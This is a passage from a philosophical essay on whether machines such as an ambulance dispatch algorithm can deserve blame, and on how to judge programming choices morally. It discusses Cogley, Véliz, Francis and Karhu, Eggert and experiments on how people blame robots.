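Guilt partly serves this purpose in people, and Cogley calls the robot's equivalent "machine guilt". It requires ways of representing that the robot has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and a mechanism by which these representations change how the robot evaluates its possible actions. It needn't be unpleasant or conscious. Cogley supposes that the robots would feel no pain and would have moral abilities only in the area they were trained for, much as an expert Go program can't play chess.

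Cogley thinks someone deserves blame if the functions of blame are appropriately directed at them. One function is to judge an act as wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. He thinks a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame even though it couldn't suffer, because it could commit a wrong, accept criticism, and tell people that it was changing its ways. He accepts that nobody could punish it in the strict sense, because punishment has to harm someone. But people could do something similar, which he calls "punishment*", such as disabling the robot to express condemnation. This could still deter, teach and restore trust. If some people felt cheated because the robot hadn't suffered, Cogley would say that this casts doubt on their reasons for punishing humans.

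A crude version of machine guilt would be easy to add to the dispatch algorithm. A supervisor could mark a dispatch as wrong and rate its seriousness from 1 to 5. The program would then store the rating, lower the scores of similar options in future, and display a message admitting the error. These additions would make the program no more blameworthy than a spam filter with a button for reporting mistakes, even though they seem to supply every part of Cogley's definition.

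Cogley would rightly reply that his robots have much more than this, since they are sensitive to moral considerations and form and revise their own beliefs, desires and values. But then his argument depends mainly on these abilities rather than on machine guilt, and Véliz thinks machines can't have them. The second function of blame raises the same problem. We want a wrongdoer to acknowledge what she did because that shows she understands it, so blame hasn't achieved its purpose if a program displays the right message without understanding it.

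Cogley asks why designers shouldn't build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. He replies that this depends on how closely we want to copy the way we punish people, and concedes that punishment* might be unnecessary. People often need more than a calm explanation, but a supervisor's rating could give a program all the information that a punishment would. Punishment* would then serve mainly to express condemnation, which Cogley thinks would show our enemies that we take their lives seriously. Véliz calls punishing robots "mere staging", because locking up something that doesn't value freedom takes nothing from it. Relatives of the dead soldiers might well agree with her and want an apology from a human being.

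Cogley's argument is more of a challenge to people who justify punishing humans solely as a way to deter and educate them. If a robot could be deterred and educated in the same way, these people would need another reason to exempt it from punishment.

### Machines as manipulated people

The 2022 dissertation *Reasons-Responsive Machine Compatibilism* uses the theory of free will to address the responsibility gap. It objects that existing work rules out responsible machines by assuming that nothing whose behaviour is determined can be responsible, an assumption that compatibilists reject about people. The dissertation adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory, on which people can be responsible for an act, even in a deterministic world, if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. It concludes that current and near-future systems are like people who respond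 to reasons but have been manipulated.

If a hypnotist secretly made a human dispatcher care about fees and not about lives, the dispatcher would still compare the calls intelligently, and she would choose differently if the fees changed. But most people would blame the hypnotist for her choices, because he decided what she would respond to. The designers of the fee-maximising algorithm also decided what it would respond to, though not in secret.

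The hypnotist also overrode values the dispatcher already had, while the algorithm had no earlier values for its designers to override. Designing a program is therefore less objectionable than hypnotising a person, but this hardly makes the program more responsible, since it has no other values that could lead it to resist.

The Stanford entry reports a related argument by Hakli and Mäkelä, who hold that robots can't have the autonomy that moral agency requires because their capacities are engineered and programmed. One objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and we still blame adults. Parents do have much less control than programmers, and people can later drop the values they were taught. But these are differences of degree, so a machine with a loose enough design and varied enough experience might be no more manipulated than we are.

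The comparison between programming and manipulation complicates any attempt to close the responsibility gap. The comparison is strong when designers settle exactly what a program responds to, and they then bear much of the responsibility for what it does. Leaving more to learning weakens both the comparison and the designers' control. But the program may not become responsible when its designers stop being responsible, because it can become unpredictable without becoming free or acquiring values of its own.

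The dissertation attributes responsibility for a system's outputs and their immediate consequences to its users. This is a little surprising, since the designer seems more like the hypnotist than the user does, but it is plausible when users decide what the system will count. If engineers supply a general dispatch program and the operator sets it to maximise fees, the operator is mainly to blame for the results. If a vendor builds in the preference for fees and hides it from the ambulance service, the vendor is mainly to blame. An innocent service may still have to compensate the victims, even though it hasn't manipulated anything.

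Blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame for another. If two people push a third off a cliff together, each is fully guilty of murder. Even if a machine one day deserved some blame, its makers wouldn't automatically deserve less. Cogley agrees that programmers and commanders who act wrongly should face punishment in proportion to their own responsibility.

### How people judge machines

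People already blame machines in some circumstances. Cogley describes an experiment that Kahn and colleagues published in 2012, in which participants played a game with a robot called Robovie as the judge. They had to find seven items in a short time, which was easy enough that everyone found more. But Robovie insisted that each had found only five. Many became visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. None held a vending machine accountable, while most held human beings fully accountable.

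In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle and colleagues compared judgements of robots and humans in the same dilemma, using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Each participant read about either a human or a robot that could divert a runaway train away from four miners, killing one person instead. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought diverting it was permissible. They seem to have wanted the robot, more than the human, to choose as a maximiser would.

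In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) presented people with dozens of scenarios, telling some that a human had acted and others that a machine had done the same thing. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. After an unlucky choice, people might therefore forgive a human dispatcher who meant well but not the dispatch algorithm, even if it had made the same reasonable estimate.

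People also judge brakes by outcomes, so some participants who say they blame a machine may mean only that it performed badly. Others may feel something like resentment. Cogley expects people to find advanced robots deserving of punishment. He cites research suggesting that people see robots as thinking and acting but not feeling, and that they link deserving punishment with thinking and acting. Danaher, according to Cogley, predicts that people won't want to punish robots, because robots won't seem to deserve it. The Robovie result favours Cogley to some extent, but getting annoyed with a robot over a game is much milder than wanting to punish one for a death.

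None of these findings shows that a machine deserves blame. In the Robovie experiment, the researchers secretly controlled the robot, though 71% of participants thought it was operating by itself. Participants who held it accountable were therefore blaming it for what the researchers made it do. Medieval courts, as Cogley mentions, executed pigs for murder and convicted locusts of destroying crops, but those verdicts don't show that the animals were guilty. If blame must be deserved, it depends on whether the machine has the necessary capacities, and a survey can show only whether people think it does.

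People's reactions are directly relevant to someone who judges blame by its effects. The experiments would be more useful to such a person if participants could divide blame between a machine, its designers and its operator. If participants blamed the designers less when the machine seemed more human, even though it had been designed just as carefully, that would give some experimental support to Véliz's fear that machines will take the blame for their makers.

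## What can be judged if the algorithm is not an agent

Even if the sceptics are right that the dispatch algorithm is not a moral agent, it still affects who lives and who dies, and the ambulance service has to decide whether to keep using it. Hardly anyone denies that people can judge that decision morally. People disagree about what judgements anyone can make of the algorithm itself, and about what standard the service should hold it to.

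### Judging anything by its effects

Act consequentialists apply their standard directly to acts, and rule consequentialists apply it directly to rules. Shelly Kagan (2000) calls the things a theory judges directly its "evaluative focal points". In *Global Consequentialism* (2000), Pettit and Smith apply the standard directly to everything. They hold that the right act is the best act available, the right rule is the best rule available, and the same goes for motives, beliefs and everything else.

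On this view, the right dispatch algorithm is the available one with the best consequences, and it can be right in this sense without having acted rightly. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit 2024) similarly allows consequentialists to rank political institutions and strategies for acquiring knowledge. Greaves (2020) applies the idea to the laws of war. The best laws may use the notion of rights, but on a global consequentialist view, this is only because regulating wars this way tends to have better results. Likewise, the best dispatch algorithm might be a list of fixed rules rather than a maximiser.

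An act consequentialist could instead judge the algorithm indirectly, by how often it selects the right option. Kagan points out a problem with judging rules this way, since one disastrous act can do more harm than several mildly harmful ones. Suppose program X selects the worse option in 40 of every 1,000 calls and loses 0.1 lives each time, while program Y does so in only 5 calls but loses a whole life each time. Y selects the right option more often, but it loses 5 lives per 1,000 calls, compared with 4 for X.

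The obvious repair is to weigh each mistake by how much good it loses. Kagan thinks that anyone who does this has practically abandoned the view that only acts can be evaluated directly. Richard Chappell, in *What Global Consequentialism Isn't* (2009), considers Kagan's claim an important error. An act consequentialist can compare X and Y by looking only at their selections. But algorithms also have effects that don't come from any selection. If callers learn how the algorithm works and start exaggerating their symptoms, someone who judges it only by its selections may blame the callers' lies and miss that the algorithm prompted them.

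### Whether this treats algorithms like the weather

"Everything else" includes climates and eye colours, and it sounds odd to call a climate "right". If we can judge a maximiser only by its effects, judging it seems no different in kind from judging a climate.

In *The Parity Thesis* (2010), Chappell argues that acts differ from climates and eye colours because agents can respond to reasons and answer for failing to. McElwee thinks consequentialist judgements of things other than acts make most sense as claims about what people have reason to do (*The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, 2019). "This is the right algorithm" would then mean roughly that the service has most reason to use it. McElwee finds a consequentialist treatment implausible for moral concepts that concern what there is reason to feel. Blame seems to be one of these, since blaming something can be useful without being deserved.

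A global consequentialist can accept most of this. Pettit distinguishes a weak sense of "right", in which an option is right if it best promotes the good, from a strong sense, in which it is also obligatory. Whether the best option is obligatory depends partly on whether we would be willing to blame someone for not taking it. Pettit is discussing people, but a maximiser's selection can also be right in the weak sense. If a maximiser isn't something we can blame, the strong sense doesn't apply.

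The comparison with the weather is also a weaker objection than it sounds. Where people can influence the climate, they can sensibly ask which possible climate would be best, and nobody thinks this makes the climate an agent. An ambulance service has far more control over its software than anyone has over the climate, so a verdict on the software is much more useful.

Unlike the weather, an algorithm can be defective, as the driver's brake was. Judith Jarvis Thomson goes further, holding that a toaster ought to toast bread. But *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) points out that Thomson's "ought" is not a moral one. In her sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire when an authorised person tells it to, even if the target is an innocent civilian. In the same sense, the fee-maximising dispatcher ought to leave the crash victims and collect the higher fee.

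Pettit thinks that when someone acts out of respect or loving care, the respect or love she gives is itself a consequence of her act. A human dispatcher who stays on the line because he cares about a frightened caller may give her something that a program using the same words does not. So two dispatchers who save the same number of people needn't be equally good, even for a consequentialist. Still, few callers would accept a much lower chance of survival for sincere concern.

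### When robots should do the wrong thing

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves start from the premise that robots aren't moral agents in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (Oxford University Press). According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, their thesis is that an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist, but that this doesn't mean human beings may create robots that follow it.

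1. Common-sense morality includes constraints, such as a ban on killing one person to save five, which hold even when breaking them would have the best results.
2. These constraints bind only moral agents.
3. Robots aren't moral agents, so the constraints don't bind them.
4. Without constraints, the only standard left for a robot's behaviour is how good its results are. So robots should do whatever has the best results.
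5. The people who build robots are moral agents, so the constraints do bind them.
6. So it may be wrong for people to build a robot that behaves as robots should.

The fourth and sixth steps are consistent, though they sound contradictory, because they concern different things. Suppose a landslide kills one driver but blocks the road in time to stop a full bus from reaching a collapsed bridge. It is better that the landslide happened, but nobody would have been entitled to start it. Someone who believes in constraints can say the same about a robot that kills one person to save five.

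The weak point is the word "should" in the fourth step. If constraints don't bind robots because robots have no duties, then robots have no duty to produce the best results either. Francis and Karhu think it is misleading at best to talk about what current machines ought to do. The fourth step can still mean that it would be better if robots produced the best results, but most opponents of consequentialism already accept that and deny only that people may always bring those results about. So the two halves are consistent, but the first is less of a concession to consequentialism than it appears.

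The first half would also have little practical use if it were always wrong to build the robots it recommends. According to Francis and Karhu, Talbot and his colleagues allow that building them may sometimes be permissible. They suggest that the reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to the benefit's probability, while a constraint against causing harm may weaken faster as the harm becomes less likely. It might then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% risk of death for a 0.01% chance of curing the headaches.

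Suppose it takes 100 saved lives to justify killing one person, and that the weight of this constraint is proportional to the square of the probability of the killing. A designer is deciding whether a car should kill one person to save five in a situation with a 1-in-10,000 chance of arising. The expected benefit is 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005 lives, which outweighs the constraint at 100 × 0.0001² = 0.000001. If the constraint were proportional to the probability itself, its weight would be 0.01 and it would outweigh the benefit.

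Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming would work so differently from reasons to benefit. The proposal also conflicts with independence, one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Even if the proposal is right, it helps only someone who programs a few machines. If a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them ever gets into the situation is about 0.0045%, so its designers are practically certain that the program will kill someone.

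In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) describe a difficulty that arises whichever standard designers choose. Robots may lack mental capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. If robots become intelligent enough to ease that worry, they may have moral standing, and creating them to do our bidding may be wrong. Jenkins and Purves conclude that designers will have serious trouble making AI decide moral questions reliably, whether or not it is conscious.

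The two worries differ somewhat in kind. A conscious dispatcher that never slept and could never resign might decide very reliably, and the objection would be to how the service treated it. The worries would be connected if its moral standing prevented engineers from testing it to destruction or rewriting its values whenever it made a mistake. Semler's position suggests a way to avoid both, since a system that understood morality without being conscious might decide well and have no feelings to hurt, but nobody knows how to build one. The dispatch algorithm raises only the first worry.

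### Programs that people know about in advance

Francis and Karhu argue against what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that programmers may make a machine do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial human being would be permitted to do it in the same situation. They reject this view even though they agree with almost everyone else that current machines have no moral obligations.

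Francis and Karhu's main idea is that programming a machine is more like acquiring a disposition than like acting. Someone who programs a car to brake for pedestrians gives it a disposition that it may never act on or may act on hundreds of times. Derek Parfit argued that when other people can see our dispositions, it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. Francis and Karhu think it can likewise be permissible to give a machine a disposition to do what would be wrong for a person.

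In Francis and Karhu's main example, a police force replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to every kidnapping by immediately killing both kidnappers and hostages. The police announce this in advance. If potential kidnappers believe them, there will probably be no kidnappings, and the robots will never fire. It may therefore be permissible to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. Francis and Karhu make a similar argument about a device that destroys the world in response to a nuclear attack. If rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong, building it would prevent nuclear war.

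The deterrent has to work extremely well, though. Suppose human negotiators handle 20 kidnappings a year and lose two hostages, while each attack by the robots would kill three. The robots would lose fewer hostages than the negotiators only if kidnappings fell to fewer than one every 18 months. Some kidnappers are desperate or haven't heard the announcement, so a real police force would have good reason not to try this. But the thesis is supposed to hold in every case, so one convincing counterexample refutes it.

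Consequentialists can accept the argument as easily as their critics can, because programming the robots and ordering an attack are different acts with different consequences. A similar case could arise in dispatching if callers learn that the algorithm counts victims and some invent an extra one. The service could announce that anyone who lies will go to the bottom of the list next time, and program the algorithm accordingly. If this stopped the lying, nobody would suffer from the penalty. But if a former liar called while having a heart attack, a human dispatcher ought to send the ambulance. In practice, people also exaggerate because they panic, so the algorithm would sometimes carry out the threat, and the service should probably not make it.

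### Programmers who don't know who will be harmed

Francis and Karhu's other argument concerns what programmers don't know. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have the same rare disease and have blood types A, B and AB respectively. The disease will soon reach an A, B or AB stage, the same one for all three patients, and each stage is equally likely. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and fatal to the other two. A medical robot can give a drug to all three or to none. The drug reverses the effect, killing the patient who would have lived and curing the other two.

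| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

If a doctor already knows the stage, giving the drug means knowingly killing a healthy patient to save two others, and most people would be reluctant to do that. But suppose someone has to permanently set the robot's program before the disease reaches any stage. Programming it to give the drug cuts each patient's chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/3, and this seems permissible. The robot will then do what the doctor is not permitted to do, which contradicts the Reduction to Acts Thesis.

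One objection appeals to the Principle of Full Information, which Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend. Under this principle, if we would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, we should rank them that way now. Someone who knew what stage the disease would reach would have to withhold the drug, whatever that stage was, so the programmer should apparently withhold it too.

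Francis and Karhu doubt that common-sense morality fits this principle. Most people think it is better to prevent one death than any number of headaches. But the extra traffic from delivering aspirin for minor pains is bound to kill a few people. If we knew who would die, we would stop the deliveries, but hardly anyone thinks we should stop them when we don't know.

They also argue directly for using the drug by imagining three separate drugs, each affecting only one patient. Ali's would cut his chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3 without affecting anyone else, much as a risky operation might for someone with cancer. It would be absurd to refuse him the drug just because it might kill him, and the same goes for Bianca and Annabelle. But giving all three patients their separate drugs has exactly the same effect as giving everyone the original drug.

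Utilitarians would give the drug even if they knew who would die, so in this case they think the robot should do what a person should do. The case is a counterexample only for people who believe in constraints, and they can sometimes avoid the constraint in question by deciding early and leaving the rest to a machine.

Johann Frick thinks that people shouldn't be able to avoid moral judgment simply by leaving an action to a machine. On his Decomposition Test, a multi-stage procedure is permissible only if the actions at every stage, including those of a machine, are justifiable to each person at that time. He imagines 100 children with paraplegia and an automatic process that picks ten of them by lottery, kills them in medical experiments, and uses the results to cure the rest. He thinks starting the process would be wrong, even if every child would be better off accepting a 10% chance of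 death for a 90% chance of a cure.

Francis and Karhu reply that only what people do in programming and using a machine can be justified or unjustified, not what the machine itself does. They also change Frick's example so that a button kills ten children at random and doctors then experiment on the bodies. None of the children had objected to this use of their bodies. Nobody would find any later stage unjustifiable, but pressing the button seems just as bad as in Frick's version. They suggest that the wrong in both cases is killing children to use their bodies, which Frick's test doesn't explain.

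The case is harder to judge if somebody can still stop the medical robot once the disease has reached the relevant stage. If it would then be wrong to let the robot kill Ali, the programmer has set up a killing that a doctor ought to prevent. Francis and Karhu consider limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override. This keeps the argument consistent, but people often have good reason to want an override.

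They also find some promise in another answer, which is that fair programming makes it permissible not to interfere later. Suppose ten people could have 10 units of well-being each, or eight of them could have 12 while the other two have 5. The unequal division has the higher average, 10.6, and a fair lottery gives everyone the same chance of being among the eight. After the draw, it seems reasonable to respect the result, even though the two losers would now prefer an equal division. Similarly, the patients' equal chances might justify not interfering with the robot.

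Being in everyone's interest beforehand isn't always enough to justify a policy. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill imagine a community that fits its ambulances with AI-controlled brakes, which make it impossible to avoid running over a pedestrian if more patients on board would die because the ambulance stopped. This might improve everyone's chances of survival, but it seems wrong. Francis and Karhu take no position on how much such arguments can justify and claim only that each person's interest provides some justification. They also aren't sure what should replace the Reduction to Acts Thesis. An obvious candidate is that we may give a machine any disposition a person would be allowed to acquire, but becoming a worse person may be bad for someone in a way that programming a machine is not.

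### Handing harmful choices to something without duties

The philosopher Linda Eggert is more troubled by machines that lack duties. On the usual view, someone violates a person's right only by breaching a duty to that person. If a self-driving car has no duties, it is unclear how it could violate the rights of a pedestrian it kills.

Eggert considers treating such deaths as bad luck, like being struck by lightning, but thinks this ignores the victims' rights. Thomson once argued that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can violate anyone's rights. Eggert doubts that Thomson's view can be reconciled with the idea that only responsible agents have duties. Designers could make a machine behave as though it had duties, but Eggert thinks that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it.

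Francis and Karhu's approach suggests, more simply, that the people who programmed or deployed the car violated the pedestrian's rights. This explanation works well when those people acted wrongly. Eggert is concerned with machines so independent that nobody can trace the harm to a human breach of duty. The responsibility gap would also arise in these cases. She argues that even then victims can have a claim to compensation from those who caused or benefited from the harm.

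Eggert also points out that people might be able to make a forbidden act permissible by delegating it to a robot, which she calls perverting permissibility. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If this is wrong partly because it is a bad way for an agent to treat someone, that part of the wrong disappears when a robot does the pushing. Talbot and his colleagues would presumably say that the robot's push is no longer wrong but that putting the robot on the bridge still might be. Eggert suggests concentrating on the man's right not to be used in this way, which is the same whether a person or a robot pushes him.

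She proposes that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to those who can want to do the right thing. We wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge, even if they were competent. She thinks this matters more for criminal sentencing than for sorting recycling. Dispatching ambulances is closer to sentencing, since it involves leaving some people to die.

Other considerations could still outweigh this reason. Eggert herself says it would be fetishistic to prefer more harm just so that there is somebody to hold responsible for it. For the same reason, it seems hard to defend letting more patients die so that someone who cares can choose between them. Her proposal is strongest when a human dispatcher would save about as many people as the algorithm, or when staff could review the difficult calls without much delay.

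### The selection, the algorithm and the service

The dispatch algorithm selected the crash because the expected number of lives saved was 1.0 there and 0.9 for the alternative. Given those estimates, the crash was the better option, and it would have been even if a coin toss had picked it. If the crash victims then die, the result is bad, but the algorithm has not failed in any duty. The selection also broke no constraint against killing. A human dispatcher could permissibly have sent the ambulance to the same place, so the Reduction to Acts Thesis gives a sensible answer here.

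The algorithm can be judged by comparing it, over many calls, with the alternatives available to the ambulance service. The pattern of its selections can matter even when each selection looks fine. The abstract of Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2020) lists the difference between doing something once and doing it many times among the ways the morality of programming might diverge from the morality of acting. Suppose patients in a remote village have a 0.6 chance of survival if an ambulance comes, and patients in town have a 0.7 chance. Whenever both need the only ambulance, the algorithm sends it to the town. Sending it to the village in one of every ten such conflicts would mean one more expected death per 100 conflicts. An algorithm that maximises only expected survivors will never do this, but a service that cares about fairness might reasonably prefer one that does.

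The people who run the service can do wrong in the full sense, and their situation resembles that of the medical robot's programmers. When they adopt the algorithm, they don't know who will be the lone patient and who will be in the crash. If each of the three people was equally likely to be in any of the three positions, sending the ambulance to the crash gives each of them about a 33% chance of survival, compared with 30% if it goes to the lone patient. That is a good justification to offer everyone in advance.

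But the chances aren't equal. Someone whose probability of being the lone patient is *q* survives with probability 0.5 × (1 − *q*) if the ambulance goes to the crash, and 0.9 × *q* if it doesn't. The policy is against her interests once *q* is above about 0.36. An elderly man who lives alone and doesn't drive could easily be above that threshold. The service can truthfully tell him that its policy saves more people, but not that it improves his own chances.

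An ambulance service can also be wrong to use an algorithm that makes the best selection in a particular case. Suppose the crash victims' chance of survival is only 0.4, so the lone patient is the better choice. The fee-maximising algorithm selects her too, but only because she brings in more money. It is still a bad algorithm for an ambulance service to use, and the managers who installed it knowing that it maximised fees did wrong. If she survives, she has no complaint about where the ambulance went, but she can complain about managers who would have let her die if someone else had been more profitable.
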